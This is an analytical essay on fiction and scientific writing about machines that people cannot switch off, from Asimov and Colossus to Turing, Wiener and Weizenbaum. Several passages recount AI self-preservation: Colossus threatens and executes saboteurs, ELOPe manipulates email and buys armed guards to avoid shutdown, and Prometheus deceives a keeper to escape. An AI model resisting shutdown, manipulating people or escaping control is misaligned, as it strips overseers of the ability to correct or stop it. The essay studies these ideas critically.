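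Byerley is horrified and objects that the Society was right and humanity has lost its say in its own future. Calvin replies that it never had one, since it was always at the mercy of the climate, the fortunes of war and economic forces it did not understand. The Machines do understand those forces, and she thinks the result may be wonderful because every conflict can now be avoided, although the Machines themselves cannot be. But unlike the weather, the Machines notice when people work against them and arrange for those people to lose their jobs. People may also learn to control a force of nature, whereas Calvin herself says that nobody can stop the Machines.

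Byerley, the character most disturbed by the rule of machines, may be a robot himself, which might give him less reason than most to object. An earlier story in the collection raises the suspicion, and Calvin believes that he was one.

Readers disagree about the story much as Calvin and Byerley do. TV Tropes' *The Evitable Conflict* lists it among the few stories in which Asimov wrote about robots taking over the world. Asimov Reviews, a site devoted to his work, sees a golden picture of a world under the Three Laws and finds the story rather dull. Asimov himself probably leaned towards Calvin. Googe (2017), in a thesis that discusses his robots, writes that even after the horrors of the Second World War he still believed technology could help humanity and prevent conflict. Asimov nevertheless gave Byerley the objection that later writers on AI would take more seriously.

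### Dick's factories

Philip K. Dick's "Autofac" replaces the wise planner with a system that can barely hold a conversation. The website Philip K. Dick Fans dates the manuscript to October 1954 or shortly before, and *Galaxy* printed it in November 1955. During a world war, the Institute of Applied Cybernetics set up a network of automatic factories to supply the population. The war is now over, but the knowledge of how to give the network new orders was destroyed in it. Driverless trucks still bring food, clothing and medicine to neat settlements of survivors, and the factories are using up the planet's minerals to make these goods.

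The survivors want to run their own industry. Three of them smash a delivery, and the truck unloads an identical one. They load the boxes back on, and the truck dumps them again. Finally, they spit out the milk and report that it is "pizzled", a word they have made up. The factory cannot interpret the complaint, so it sends a talking machine to investigate, and the three tell the machine to shut the network down.

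The network does have a rule for shutting down. The factories will stop when their production "merely duplicates outside production". There is currently no outside production, so they continue. One of the men points out that people could make their own milk only if they had the equipment, and the network controls all of it. The factories also search everywhere for raw materials. While they run, nobody else can start the production that would shut them down.

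Nothing in the story suggests that the network planned this as a way to stay in business. The talking machine warns its listeners that it is purposeful but incapable of conceptual thought. The factories collect materials because they have orders to produce goods, and they would stop if the condition were met. The designers are at fault because they wrote a sensible rule for handing work back to people but forgot that the network would hold everything people needed to take it back. By the test used above, this is not deliberate entrenchment, although the effect on the survivors is the same.

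The men also try force, but when they beat the talking machine to pieces, a repair team collects the parts and a replacement comes through the door. Their leader, O'Neill, then finds two neighbouring factories that are both short of tungsten and sets them against each other. He gathers a heap of the metal from surgical instruments, cutting tools and electrical switches, and leaves it where their territories meet. The two factories fight over it and recruit allies, and soon the settlement receives a message that all shipments have stopped until further notice.

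A year later, the survivors are living with the loss of the factories. They wear coarse cloth, grow ragged wheat with handmade tools and trade between settlements by horse-drawn cart. The loss is severe, but they have not starved, whereas the loss in "The Machine Stops" is fatal. They had expected to lose much less, because they had meant to take over the factories, but the fighting has wrecked them. Looking at the ruins of the nearest one, O'Neill asks whether this was what they had wanted. He and a companion climb down to salvage machinery, but it has fused together and they have no hoists to lift what is left.

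One sealed level at the bottom of the factory is still working. It fires small capsules into the sky, and where they land, tiny machines crawl out and start building miniature copies of the factory. O'Neill cannot decide whether this is good or bad. The network that the survivors gave up so much to destroy is growing back, and some of the capsules may be leaving the Earth.

### The stories side by side

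| | What people depend on | Who brings the dependence about | Whether the machine means to be hard to remove | What happens when people try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Williamson's humanoids | Work and care of every kind | The humanoids, using methods Sledge helped to plan | Yes, because Sledge designed them to guard their orders | They block every attempt and alter the minds of those who made it |
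| Asimov's Machines | Economic planning, and through it food, jobs and peace | People, by following good advice | Yes, as a conclusion from the First Law | Their opponents lose influence before they can try |
| Dick's factories | Food, clothing, tools and medicine | The wartime designers, and the loss of every other source | Apparently not | People wreck the network and live poorly until it begins to regrow |

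Only Asimov's Machines conclude that they must survive because people depend on them. Williamson's humanoids would defend the Central just as fiercely if nobody needed them, and Dick's factories would shut down if somebody else could do their work.

In all three stories, resistance gives the machines something they can use. The humanoids copy an assassin's shield and keep Sledge's source of power. Asimov's Machines treat each act of disobedience as data for the next calculation. O'Neill once short-circuited a factory's fence to steal its records, and the factory put up a better fence. When his friends beat the talking machine, he stands aside because he expects the attack to teach the network to build more defences.

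## Colossus and its successors in fiction, 1966–2017

Dennis Feltham Jones, a British writer who had been a naval commander in the Second World War, published his first novel, *Colossus*, in 1966. In it, the United States gives a computer called Colossus command of its nuclear weapons so that no human error can start a war, and then cannot take back command. The film *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), directed by Joseph Sargent, tells nearly the same story.

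### Handing over the missiles

In the film, the President announces that a machine has been responsible for the country's defence since three o'clock that morning. He argues that people make mistakes and can no longer risk making them, whereas Colossus feels no fear, hate or envy. The fan blog Probe Search quotes a better argument from the President's speech in the novel, which he takes from the philosopher Bertrand Russell. A man may walk a tightrope safely for ten minutes, but nobody should expect him to do it for two hundred years without an accident. Likewise, if the chance of an accidental nuclear war were 1% a year, the chance of at least one in two hundred years would be about 87%.

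This is a good reason to want something safer than human command, but not to make the change permanent, as the builders of Colossus do. The computer fills caverns under the Rocky Mountains, runs on its own nuclear reactor and is surrounded by a moat of radiation. At the start of the film, its designer, Charles Forbin, walks alone past the banks of equipment, switching them on, and leaves by a retractable bridge, after which nobody can go in. Sci-Fi Film Fiesta's *Colossus* (2020), a scene-by-scene account, quotes his description of the machine as "self-sufficient, self-protected, self-generated". He later says that his team spent eleven thousand man-years making it impenetrable. Kirkus Reviews (1967) noted the same feature in the novel, where nobody can touch Colossus once it has started, let alone turn it off.

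A barrier like this makes sense against Soviet saboteurs, but the builders, like Sledge in Williamson's story, locked themselves out as well.

The President is glad to give up responsibility for millions of lives, and tells the project team that Colossus will now take the "buck" that President Truman said stopped with him. In the novel, he rushes the machine into service despite Forbin's doubts. The film's Forbin is more confident and assures the public that Colossus cannot think creatively. *Evil AI @ The Movies*, from the USC Institute for Creative Technologies, asks why the Air Force would pay for a machine meant to put the entire military out of work. The question is fair, because a country that has given up its armed forces cannot quickly go back to defending itself.

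### Guardian and the ultimatum

Colossus soon reports that there is another system, a similar Soviet computer called Guardian, and asks for a link to it in words that sound like an order. Forbin at first suspects a prank by his staff. They refuse and tell the machine not to ask again. When half an hour passes without another request, they conclude that they are still in charge.

The President allows the link anyway, because he hopes to learn what the Soviet machine can do. Colossus has just given Guardian's location more precisely than the Central Intelligence Agency could. This is one of the few points in the film where Colossus gains power by being useful.

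The two computers begin with simple arithmetic, advance within moments to mathematics beyond any human, and settle on a language that only they can read. Neither government can tell whether its machine is giving away military secrets, so they agree to cut the link. Colossus replies that it will take action, then launches a missile at a Siberian oil complex, and Guardian launches one at an air base in Texas. The governments hurriedly restore the link, and Colossus shoots down the missile heading for Texas, but the other destroys the oil complex and a nearby town. In the novel the machines intercept both missiles, though the explosions kill thousands of people.

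Frightened officials in both governments lie about what happened, so Colossus has no need to deceive anyone. Soviet officials blame a meteorite. The American President says that a test missile malfunctioned and that Colossus safely destroyed it, so the public hears that the machine has just saved Texas. In terms of the removal rule, this lowers the harm people expect from Colossus and raises the value they put on its services.

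### Overload and disarmament

Forbin flies to Rome to meet Guardian's designer, Kuprin, in secret. The machines find out and order Forbin home. They threaten to destroy Moscow unless Soviet agents kill Kuprin, and the agents obey. Colossus then monitors Forbin day and night through cameras and microphones. He persuades it that he needs some nights alone with a colleague, Cleo Markham, who pretends to be his mistress and carries messages to the others.

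Forbin decides that nobody can overload Colossus or break into it, and that its real power lies in the missiles. Technicians must service the missiles regularly, so he proposes that they replace each trigger with a dummy, which would let the missile fly but stop its warhead from exploding. The work would take three years. Colossus, by now merged with Guardian, then orders both countries to aim their missiles at the nations it does not yet control, which means servicing all of them at once. The plotters are delighted, and the President remarks that Colossus without its weapons is "just a souped-up adding machine".

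Some of the programmers also try to overload Colossus under cover of a routine test. It detects the attempt, has the men responsible executed and orders that their bodies be left in view for a day. It has also known about the dummy triggers. In a broadcast to the world, it says it let the sabotage continue so that people would learn from the punishment, and it detonates two warheads in their silos.

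The blog Probe Search finds the novel more careful than the film about how the plotters communicate. In the film they discuss their plan in a room full of telephones that Colossus can listen to, while in the novel they rely on couriers. In the blog's account of the novel, Colossus has to fire a Soviet missile at the American silo because the sabotage has worked and the warhead there will not explode. Colossus also destroys Los Angeles in the novel.

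The plot shows how a threat differs from dependence in its effect on the removal rule. Dependence raises the price of a successful shutdown, while a threat raises the price of a failed one. Let *H* be the harm people expect if they leave the machine running, *C* the removal cost, *T* the punishment for a failed attempt and *q* the chance that an attempt succeeds. If a failed attempt leaves people with both the machine and the punishment, they should try only when

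*q* × (*H* − *C*) > (1 − *q*) × *T*.

In an invented example, *H* is 50, *C* is 5 and *T* is 200. With a one-in-four chance of success, the left side is about 11 and the right side is 150, so people are better off obeying. If the dummy triggers worked, *T* would fall close to zero, and even a poor chance of shutting the computer down would be worth taking. Forbin is therefore right to target the missiles first, and Colossus has good reason to punish Forbin's helpers as a warning to others.

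### Peace on the machine's terms

In the broadcast, Colossus offers "the peace of plenty and content or the peace of unburied death". It says that its builders wanted it to prevent war and that it has done so. The critic Scott explains that this task leads to world rule because human beings cause wars, so a machine that must keep the peace has to control them. Colossus also promises to end famine, overpopulation and disease, and tells its listeners that freedom is an illusion and that they will lose only some pride.

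People in the film depend little on Colossus, although the story is commonly described as one about dependence. The abstract of *The Colossus Trilogy by D. F. Jones* (Dellinger, 2019), a summary of the trilogy, lists "technological dependence" among its themes. If Colossus stopped working during the broadcast and did nothing more, nearly everyone on Earth would be better off. They would lose a defence system that human officers had been running until very recently, and the old danger of accidental war would return, but nobody in the film mentions any other service that would fail. The President and the Soviet leader try to get rid of the machine as soon as they understand it, and never hesitate over what they would lose.

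USC's *Colossus*, an academic reading of the film, wrongly says that Colossus destroys Guardian but correctly describes the machine's power. The governments give up control irrevocably, and the machine then threatens nuclear destruction to make people comply. The reading also calls the premise implausible because both superpowers must make the same irreversible mistake. That is a reasonable objection to the barrier, but a story about dependence would not need such a premise, because people can become dependent through many small decisions that each look reversible.

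Colossus does predict in the broadcast that people will come to depend on it. It says that "time and events will strengthen my position" and that people will come to defend it, and the fuller text at TCM's *The Forbin Project* gives the reason as "the most enduring trait in man: self-interest". If Colossus ended famine, people might come to need it as Butler thought they had come to need steam, and they would then protect it even if all its missiles stopped working. The prediction is a clear early statement of entrenchment by a machine that expects to benefit from it. But Colossus presents a better life for humanity as part of its task and would probably have tried to cure diseases anyway, so its promise to do so is not good evidence of deliberate entrenchment.

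Colossus also predicts that Forbin will come to regard it with respect, awe and even love. Self-interest would keep people loyal only while Colossus delivered what it promised, but love could last longer, as reverence for the Machine does in Forster's story. The film ends with Forbin answering "Never!", and the novel ends on the same word with a question mark.

### A later reading of the film

In Fierce Network's *Where is your AI off switch now?*, the communications analyst Stephen Saunders reads the film as a forecast of modern infrastructure. He argues that electricity grids, cloud computing and networks are merging into one system, with so many backups and links that switching it off would endanger everything that relies on it. An AI running throughout that system "does not need to threaten its creators with missiles", because turning it off would do them too much harm.

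In the terms used above, Saunders describes a case where *C* is larger than *H*, so the left side of the inequality is negative. Nobody would then attempt a shutdown, even if success were certain and failure went unpunished. This account of how an AI could stay in place is coherent, but Saunders admits that Colossus uses nuclear weapons as leverage instead.

Saunders is less reliable about the film when he says that its machines do not fight and simply inherit the world. They destroy a town, order executions and detonate warheads. He also reverses the plot by saying that they become indispensable before they become dominant. Colossus is dominant within days of its activation and only predicts, in the broadcast, that it will become indispensable. Saunders moves that prediction to the beginning of the story, and anyone who cites the film as an early warning about dependence on AI is likely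 to be doing the same.

### When removal is the disaster

Jones tested the prediction in two sequels. *The Fall of Colossus* (1974) begins five years after the machine takes power. A more advanced successor now runs the world from the Isle of Wight, where the first novel also places the new computer. The film moves it to Crete. War and poverty have ended. Most sports are gone too, and crowds watch replica battleships fight each other instead. A growing movement called the Sect worships Colossus as a god and hunts for traitors, whom the machine orders beheaded. According to the description by the book's publisher, Hachette, the regime has also banned art.

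Forbin despises the Sect, but less than five years after his "Never!" he has accepted the machine's rule and works as its Director of Staff. People now have several reasons to leave Colossus on: it gives them peace and plenty, its police are everywhere, and many people adore it. Jones makes it hard to tell how much each reason matters, since a person who fears execution may well join the Sect and sound sincere.

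Colossus understands devotion poorly. It runs cruel experiments to learn about human emotion, which suggests that it cannot really manipulate people's attachment to it. In one experiment, which Dellinger recounts, it tests whether an artist will give his life to try to save the *Mona Lisa*, and he does.

Cleo, now Forbin's wife, belongs to a secret resistance called the Fellowship. She receives a radio message from Mars offering help against Colossus. When the machine imprisons her, Forbin joins the plot and collects a mathematical problem from the Martians, which the Fellowship's leader, Blake, feeds into Colossus. The machine begins to make mistakes. Before it fails altogether, it tries to warn Forbin of a danger from space that it had been preparing to meet. While Blake is still celebrating, a transmission arrives with the news that the Martians are coming and an order not to restart Colossus.

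In *Colossus and the Crab* (1977), the visitors are the two moons of Mars, which are alive. They need oxygen to shield them from radiation and plan to take half of the Earth's supply, which would kill about a quarter of humanity. The Earth has no defence against them. Even they switch parts of Colossus back on, because they want human society to keep running while they build their equipment. Blake and a small team dig into the mountain in Colorado to restart the original machine. It first sides with the Martians, reasoning that humans will need Mars as a refuge when the Sun expands and engulfs the Earth. Forbin takes command of the replica battleships and destroys the oxygen collector, but dies in the attack. Colossus then negotiates a slower, harmless supply of oxygen and stays on as humanity's guardian until people have learned enough to protect themselves.

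Here, finally, people depend on Colossus for defence and suffer for removing it. The rebels in the second novel chose reasonably given what they knew. They weighed the machine's tyranny against the services they could see, but Colossus had not told them about the most valuable one. The harm that would follow from removing a machine deters people only if they know about it. If Colossus had wanted to protect itself through dependence, it should have announced the Martian threat early and often. Its silence suggests that it was just doing its job and relying on its police to deal with rebels.

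The sequels are weaker as an argument about machines in general. Their disaster comes from invaders who arrange Colossus's failure and attack as soon as it happens. A rival planning to attack a country would have reason to help its rebels switch off its defences, but most societies that gave up a machine would face shortages and confusion rather than an invasion. Dellinger mentions that Forbin holds the world government together for a while without Colossus "through sheer bluff", which suggests that the administration was easier to replace than the defences.

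### "When the Yogurt Took Over"

The film's Colossus is vast and sits in one place. HILOBROW's *Klaatu You (41)* (2020) describes its mainframes receding as far as the eye can see. Later writers imagined machines that had no fortress and relied on contracts, correspondence and companies. In 2010, when Omohundro and Bostrom were setting out the theory of why an AI might protect itself, the American novelist John Scalzi posted a comic story on his blog that did not draw on their work.

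In Scalzi's *When the Yogurt Took Over*, researchers in Dayton, Ohio, graft a biological computer into the bacteria that ferment yogurt. One of them takes some home, and a week later her breakfast spells out in granola that it has solved nuclear fusion and wishes to meet her leaders. The yogurt soon has answers to many of the country's problems, and tells the government just enough to show that it knows much more. It asks for Ohio in exchange for the rest. When the government refuses, the yogurt says China will give it a province, and within a year it has a century-long lease on the state.

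In return, the yogurt supplies a formula that will clear the national debt in ten years, and warns that any departure from it will bring ruin. The government's best economists adjust the formula. Within five years the world economy has collapsed, except in Ohio. The government asks the yogurt to be its economic adviser, but the yogurt replies that it no longer advises and will help only if it has control. Six months later the government gives it supreme power. The yogurt then issues a plan the size of an old Manhattan phone book and promises to have anyone who departs from it shot.

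Ten years later, everyone is healthy and rich. The yogurt's factory stretches along a river in Dayton, and nothing in the story suggests that an army would have trouble reaching it. People leave the factory alone because they remember the collapse that followed when they overruled the yogurt, and they don't want to find out what would happen without it. The threat of shooting matters less because nobody wants to argue any more.

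It is harder to say whether people need the yogurt. After the first couple of years, it lets them handle their own administration and only occasionally corrects them, so they might manage perfectly well with the phone book alone. But the last people who thought they could improve on the yogurt's advice were Nobel laureates, and their failure discourages anyone from trying to manage without it. A machine can stay in place because people remember one disaster, even if they have since come to depend on it less.

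The narrator reports that some people privately suspect the yogurt of planning its rise to power. If it was clever enough to fix the national debt, they reason, it must have foreseen that human vanity would spoil its solution. It may have counted on this to gain power, and it may keep people content because that is the simplest way to ensure its own survival. If so, it entrenched itself deliberately, but the evidence is only circumstantial. The yogurt gave an honest warning, which people ignored. Its refusal to advise looks worse, because it let the crisis continue for six months when advice might have shortened it. Even so, it could have replied that the government had not followed its earlier advice.

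*The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, by the economist Jean-Paul Carvalho (2025), opens with the animated version of the story and treats as fact the suspicion that the yogurt planned the crisis to reach space. Carvalho then proposes that the yogurt may stand for the human elite who will own advanced AI, and that people should worry about who controls the controllers. This reading shifts the focus from machines that entrench themselves to the people who own them, though a company could use the same method of offering help on terms that later make the help impossible to refuse.

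Scalzi's ending raises a danger that Jones's characters do not consider, which is that the intelligence people depend on might leave. The yogurt has started launching rockets and building a spaceship, and when people offer to help, it says that it can manage. It may not need them, and if it leaves, they will lose its services even though no one switched it off.

### An e-mail program that wants its project to succeed

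In William Hertling's novel *Avogadro Corp* (2011), David Ryan, a programmer at a large internet company, leads a project called ELOPe, which rewrites e-mails to make them more persuasive. It uses people's responses to earlier messages to suggest wording likely to persuade a particular reader. The company is about to cancel the project because it uses too much computing power, so Ryan secretly adds an instruction that makes the program alter the company's e-mail to prevent the cancellation.

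Ryan's team is thrilled at first, because the project receives extra servers and programmers and its opponents stop objecting. The team later realises that the program has been arranging this by itself, redirecting money and reassigning staff through messages that seem to come from colleagues. It also buys itself armed protection. By the time Ryan and others try to shut it down, it has prepared for the attempt and survives.

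ELOPe mostly gives people what they already wanted. Managers receive convincing proposals, contractors receive paid work, and Ryan gets his career back. People approve its requests because the e-mails seem sensible, and since they don't know an AI is involved, they never have to decide whether to leave it on. Ryan has the most reason to be suspicious, but an investigation would uncover what he did, so he has little reason to speak, and his silence helps protect ELOPe from the people who run it.

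This is much closer than *Colossus* to the later worry about AI systems that gain influence from inside an organisation. Unlike Asimov's Machines, which reason their way to self-preservation, the program tries to survive because Ryan in effect orders it to. Because it works through the company's e-mail, removing it would disrupt a service that customers need, but it protects itself far more through persuasion, secrecy and, in the end, weapons.

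Hertling described the loss of a whole network in the sequel, *A.I. Apocalypse* (2012), where a virus that evolves by itself spreads to the world's computers. Cars and payment systems stop working, then emergency services and the food supply. A society that had to disconnect its computers to get rid of an AI would face much the same losses.

### The Omega Team

The physicist Max Tegmark opened *Life 3.0* (2017), a non-fiction book about the future of AI, with a short story. The Omega Team, a secret group inside a technology company, builds an AI called Prometheus that is very good at designing better AI. They let it improve itself, then put it to work making money. Prometheus begins with small paid tasks on an online marketplace and moves on to animated films and television series, which are cheap to make and extremely popular. A network of companies then sells Prometheus's inventions. The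 human employees who run these companies believe the ideas come from gifted engineers elsewhere.

The Omegas use the profits to buy influence. They set up news channels that earn people's trust by reporting well, offer free education, and support politicians who share their programme. By the end, they direct a single alliance that governs the world.

The public gets entertainment, useful products, good schooling and a more peaceful world, and people keep buying from the companies because they like the products. They do not know that Prometheus exists, so they never choose to leave it on, and they could not switch it off even if they knew. The Omegas, who can switch it off, have isolated it from the internet because they fear what it might do if it got out. But their companies and political power depend on its work, so they have a strong private reason to keep it running, whatever the danger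 to everyone else.

In the opening story, people use the machine to create the dependence. Carvalho's question about who controls the controllers fits the Omegas better than the yogurt.

Later in the book, Tegmark returns to the story and asks how Prometheus might escape. It could want to escape even if its goals were entirely kind. He compares it to the last adult on Earth, locked in a cell by small children who have asked for her help in surviving. She would want to get out because the children would be slow to follow instructions and would not let her near the tools she needed. In one version, Prometheus studies its keepers, picks out a lonely widower, and shows him a simulation of his wife so lifelike that he breaks the rules to see more, which allows Prometheus to escape.

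## From Turing to Bill Joy: scientists and critics on switching machines off, 1951–2000

Scientists were discussing how people might keep control of thinking machines fifteen years before Jones published *Colossus*. Alan Turing raised the question in two talks for BBC radio. Turing (1951) argued in *Can Digital Computers Think?* that a computer with the right program could behave like a brain. The BBC broadcast this talk on 15 May and repeated it on 3 July.

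### Turing on turning off the power

Near the end of *Can Digital Computers Think?*, Turing suggested that people dislike the idea of a thinking machine because it might think better than they do. Even if people could keep such machines subservient, "for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments", he expected humanity to "feel greatly humbled". He compared this with the possibility that pigs or rats might overtake people, which nobody worries about because it would take millions of years. He thought the danger from machines was much closer, though he meant within the next thousand years.

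Turing says little about off switches, so his remark about the power is not clearly an early warning about them. His words "even if" leave open whether people could control machines by switching them off, and he doesn't explain what might prevent it. He also doesn't describe anyone depending on the machine. The loss he describes is one of pride, which people would not regain by switching the machine off.

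An earlier part of the talk is more relevant to entrenchment, although Turing was not discussing that. He explained that a digital computer is universal, meaning that with enough storage and the right program it can replace any other calculating machine, so nobody has to keep a particular computer. The program may be harder to replace, especially if nobody knows how to write a better one, and Turing thought writing the program would be the hard part of building a mechanical brain.

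Turing (1951) gave the talk *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* on The '51 Society, a radio discussion programme made in Manchester. He thought machines would soon outstrip "our feeble powers", since they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He said people should expect them to take control at some stage, "in the way that is mentioned in Samuel Butler's 'Erewhon'".

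Turing names Butler as his predecessor but gives a different reason for the takeover. Butler's steam engines are stupid, but people cannot give them up because they need the work the engines do. Turing's machines take control because they are cleverer than people, and he never mentions people needing them. The talk is good evidence that he knew the novel, but not that he worried about dependence.

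### Wiener on correction that comes too late

Norbert Wiener, an American mathematician, founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. In the *Science* article *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) complained that people had dismissed Butler's predictions because they mistakenly believed that a machine can produce only what its makers put in, and that its makers can therefore always step in and change what it does.

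His main counterexample was a program that learned to play checkers (draughts). A simple checkers program scores each possible move by adding up factors such as pieces won and freedom of movement, each with a fixed weight. The learning program periodically reviewed past games and changed the weights to fit those that ended in wins. After 10 to 20 hours, it could beat its programmer, who had chosen the factors and the method of learning but could no longer predict the play.

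Such a program does no harm at checkers. Wiener worried about machines that act in the world faster than anyone can judge what they are doing. He compared their operators to patients with ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand because they cannot sense their body's position. People may have a working switch for a machine and still "not know, until too late, when to turn it off".

He gives the example of a bottle factory with instructions to produce as much as possible. The owner goes bankrupt because he has a huge stock of bottles he cannot sell before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier. A little arithmetic shows why a better switch would not have saved him. If a machine does damage at a rate *r*, people take a time *d* to realise that they should stop it, and stopping it takes a time *s*, then the damage by the time it stops is

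*r* × (*d* + *s*).

If the factory makes 10,000 unsaleable bottles a day and the owner takes 180 days to notice, he ends up with 1.8 million bottles even when the switch works instantly. If a new factory works ten times as fast, he has to notice within 18 days to keep the loss the same. Engineers can reduce *s*, but only a better understanding of the machine reduces *d*, so Wiener wanted understanding to keep pace with performance. He also wanted people to be sure, before they started a machine they could not interrupt, that they had given it the purpose they really wanted.

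Wiener's delay is a different problem from dependence, because the owner would gladly stop production and it would cost him almost nothing. In terms of the removal rule, the delay keeps the expected harm too low for too long. The two problems can make each other worse, since people who take years to discover a fault have also had years to build their lives around the faulty machine.

Wiener comes closer to deliberate entrenchment in a short passage about slavery. He writes that a slaveholder wants a slave who is both intelligent and obedient, but that complete intelligence and complete obedience do not go together. He supposes that many clever Greek philosophers must have dominated the less intelligent Romans who owned them, and says that Butler's catastrophe comes nearer as machines improve. Such a slave could gain power because his owner relied on his advice, but Wiener does not say how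 the slave did it. The slave also had wishes of his own before he was bought, and Arthur Samuel later disputed whether a machine would have any.

Four years later, in an interview for U.S. News & World Report's *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, Wiener put most of the blame on people. He said that the danger was "essentially intellectual laziness", the wish to leave every decision to what he called "Tin Mike". If people proved less intelligent than their machines, he thought they would be responsible for their own downfall, rather than assassinated by the machines: "That will be suicide." Kaczynski later used the same word for the deaths that would follow if people turned the machines off.

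Wiener also told the magazine that the spread of computers was irrevocable, because nobody can destroy the knowledge of how to use them. This too is a weaker claim than saying that society depends on computers, since a country may know how to build a weapon without needing it. Wiener pointed out that people who invent a weapon do not have to use it at once.

A post on the forum LessWrong, *Norbert Wiener's Paper "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation"*, notes how much the 1960 article has in common with later writing about the risks of AI. The passages in the post do resemble that writing. They concern badly chosen goals, machines that people cannot follow, and the conflict between intelligence and obedience, but none describes people who cannot do without a machine.

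### Samuel's refutation

Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who had written the checkers program, replied to Wiener in *Science* on 16 September 1960. He wrote that a machine "is not a genie" and "does not possess a will", according to Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*. He argued that, apart from the occasional malfunction, a machine puts out only what people have put in. Any intentions it seems to have are its programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions derived from these" by the programmer's rules. In his view, anyone who thinks otherwise must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion.

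This is a fair answer to anyone who expects a machine to start resenting its owners, and it shows where the comparison with slaves is weak. An enslaved Greek philosopher might have wanted his freedom whatever his owner told him to do, but a checkers program has no such desire and won't develop one by getting better at checkers.

Samuel's reply does not answer the argument about delay, because the bottle factory has no will either and bankrupts its owner by carrying out his instructions exactly. Turing had already responded to the claim that machines produce nothing new when he discussed Ada Lovelace, the nineteenth-century writer who said that a computer can do only what people know how to order it to do. Turing agreed that a machine follows orders, but saw no reason to assume that the people giving the orders know what will result.

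Samuel seems not to have noticed how much he conceded with the phrase about subsidiary intentions. By the reasoning that Omohundro later applied to a chess robot, a machine ordered to keep a city's lights on would have staying on as a subsidiary intention, with no magic and no will of its own. Samuel could reply that the programmer must first have given the machine rules for drawing such conclusions, and in 1960 nobody had. But that reply depends on what computers could do at the time, and it gets weaker as they improve. Developers now train language models on examples instead of telling them step by step how to proceed, and often cannot explain how a model reached its answer.

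Wiener had himself rejected the idea of a machine with its own will. Samuel (1981), in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, quotes a 1952 paper in which Wiener wrote that the dangers of the machine come not from "an independent will" but from people's own "stupidities and shortcomings". Wiener was more alarmed in his 1960 article, but his argument there about time still doesn't require the machine to have a will. Samuel's refutation therefore mostly addressed the references to Butler and to slaves, which Wiener could have dropped without losing his main point.

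Samuel did not change his mind. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) described the field as "neither a myth nor a threat to man" and spoke of problems that people ought in all justice to hand over to machines. Looking back in 1981, he called Wiener's later worries "almost paranoid" and largely unjustified, because computers had contributed so much to human progress. He noted that storing and processing information, which Wiener had thought computers could not do, had become their main use. Computers had indeed contributed a great deal, but their usefulness is poor evidence that people could switch them off, because a society that relies more on computers to keep its records loses more without them.

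### Weizenbaum on how computers become indispensable

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), examined that loss in his book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). In the 1960s he had written ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, and he was shocked that many users believed it had real sympathy for them. He also knew how large organisations took up computers. *Joseph Weizenbaum*, a biographical entry on a computing history site, notes that he began his career at General Electric while it was building ERMA, an automated banking system, for the Bank of America.

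*Eliza's World* (Carr, 2008), a tribute written after Weizenbaum's death, quotes the central passage on dependence from his book. Weizenbaum says that a computer becomes indispensable to a structure once it is so enmeshed in the structure's vital parts that nobody can take it out "without fatally impairing the whole structure". He admits that this is nearly a tautology, but thinks it worth stating because it reminds people that bringing computers into some activity may be "an irreversible commitment", which they would want to know before they begin.

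The book's best example is welfare in the United States. By the time claims had outgrown what clerks could handle on paper, computers were available, so officials used them to keep the existing system going. Without computers, Weizenbaum suggests, somebody might have looked for a simpler way to help the poor, such as a negative income tax, under which the tax office pays people with low incomes instead of taxing them. Once the government had built a huge computer system, many people had an interest in maintaining it and in keeping the kind of welfare it had been built to administer. The computer arrived just in time, he writes, to save institutions that might otherwise have had to change.

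He gave a similar account of banks in a 1985 interview with The Tech, MIT's student newspaper. In the 1950s, banks bought computers to handle a rapidly growing number of cheques. Without computers, they might have split the work among regional offices, a social invention that he said the computer had made unnecessary.

A computer that is indispensable today may not have been needed at the start. Suppose that a bank in 1958 can handle its cheques either by buying a computer or by opening twenty regional offices, and that each option would cost 10 units. It buys the computer. By 1978 it has closed its old bookkeeping department, its customers write ten times as many cheques, and giving up the computer would cost 200 units. A manager who then says that the bank cannot do without its computer is right. But the cost of 200 comes from what the bank has built since 1958, so it doesn't show whether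 the regional offices would have been the better choice. If the bank had opened them, it might have found them just as hard to give up.

Weizenbaum applies this to the whole country. He argues that postwar American society did not need the computer to survive, but came to need it to survive "in the form that the computer itself had been instrumental in shaping". He blames the uncritical enthusiasm of government, business and industry, and his account does not require the computer to want anything.

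Weizenbaum also explains why such systems are hard to change as well as to remove. Teams of programmers write a large program over many years, each adding to what earlier ones left, and most of them have moved on before it is in full use. Eventually nobody understands all of it. People then add to the program but hesitate to alter its existing rules, since any serious change might stop the whole system working and they might not be able to restore it. He quotes Wiener's 1960 warning about machines that people understand too late and says that it has already come true. This combines the problem of delay with the problem of dependence, because people need the program's decisions but can no longer check them.

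Kevin Kelly, an editor at *Wired* magazine, replied to Weizenbaum's passage in a piece that appears alongside Carr's tribute. He replaced "computer" with "printing" and the passage still made sense, as it would have with "writing" or "the alphabet". Societies have become irreversibly dependent on all of these, and Kelly thinks they are better off for it. He concludes that irreversible dependence on computers is no reason to worry by itself, and may even be a reason to celebrate.

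Kelly is right that people can depend on a good thing, and the difficulty of removing it matters only if they have some reason to do so. But his test works because it ignores differences between the technologies. A printing press does not decide who receives welfare, and people who distrust one printer can go to another. Weizenbaum's advice was also more modest than Kelly's answer suggests. He wanted people to examine a commitment more carefully beforehand if it might be irreversible, and they could have examined printing in the same way without banning it.

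### Kaczynski, Kurzweil and Joy

The best-known statement of the argument about dependence is the manifesto against industrial society by Theodore Kaczynski, a former mathematics professor known as the Unabomber. Between 1978 and 1995 he killed three people and injured 23 others with home-made bombs. *The Washington Post* printed the manifesto in September 1995, after he had offered to stop killing if a major newspaper published it. One of the people he maimed was the computer scientist David Gelernter. In the tributes collected with Carr's, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier counts Gelernter among the few colleagues who shared Weizenbaum's human-centred view of computing.

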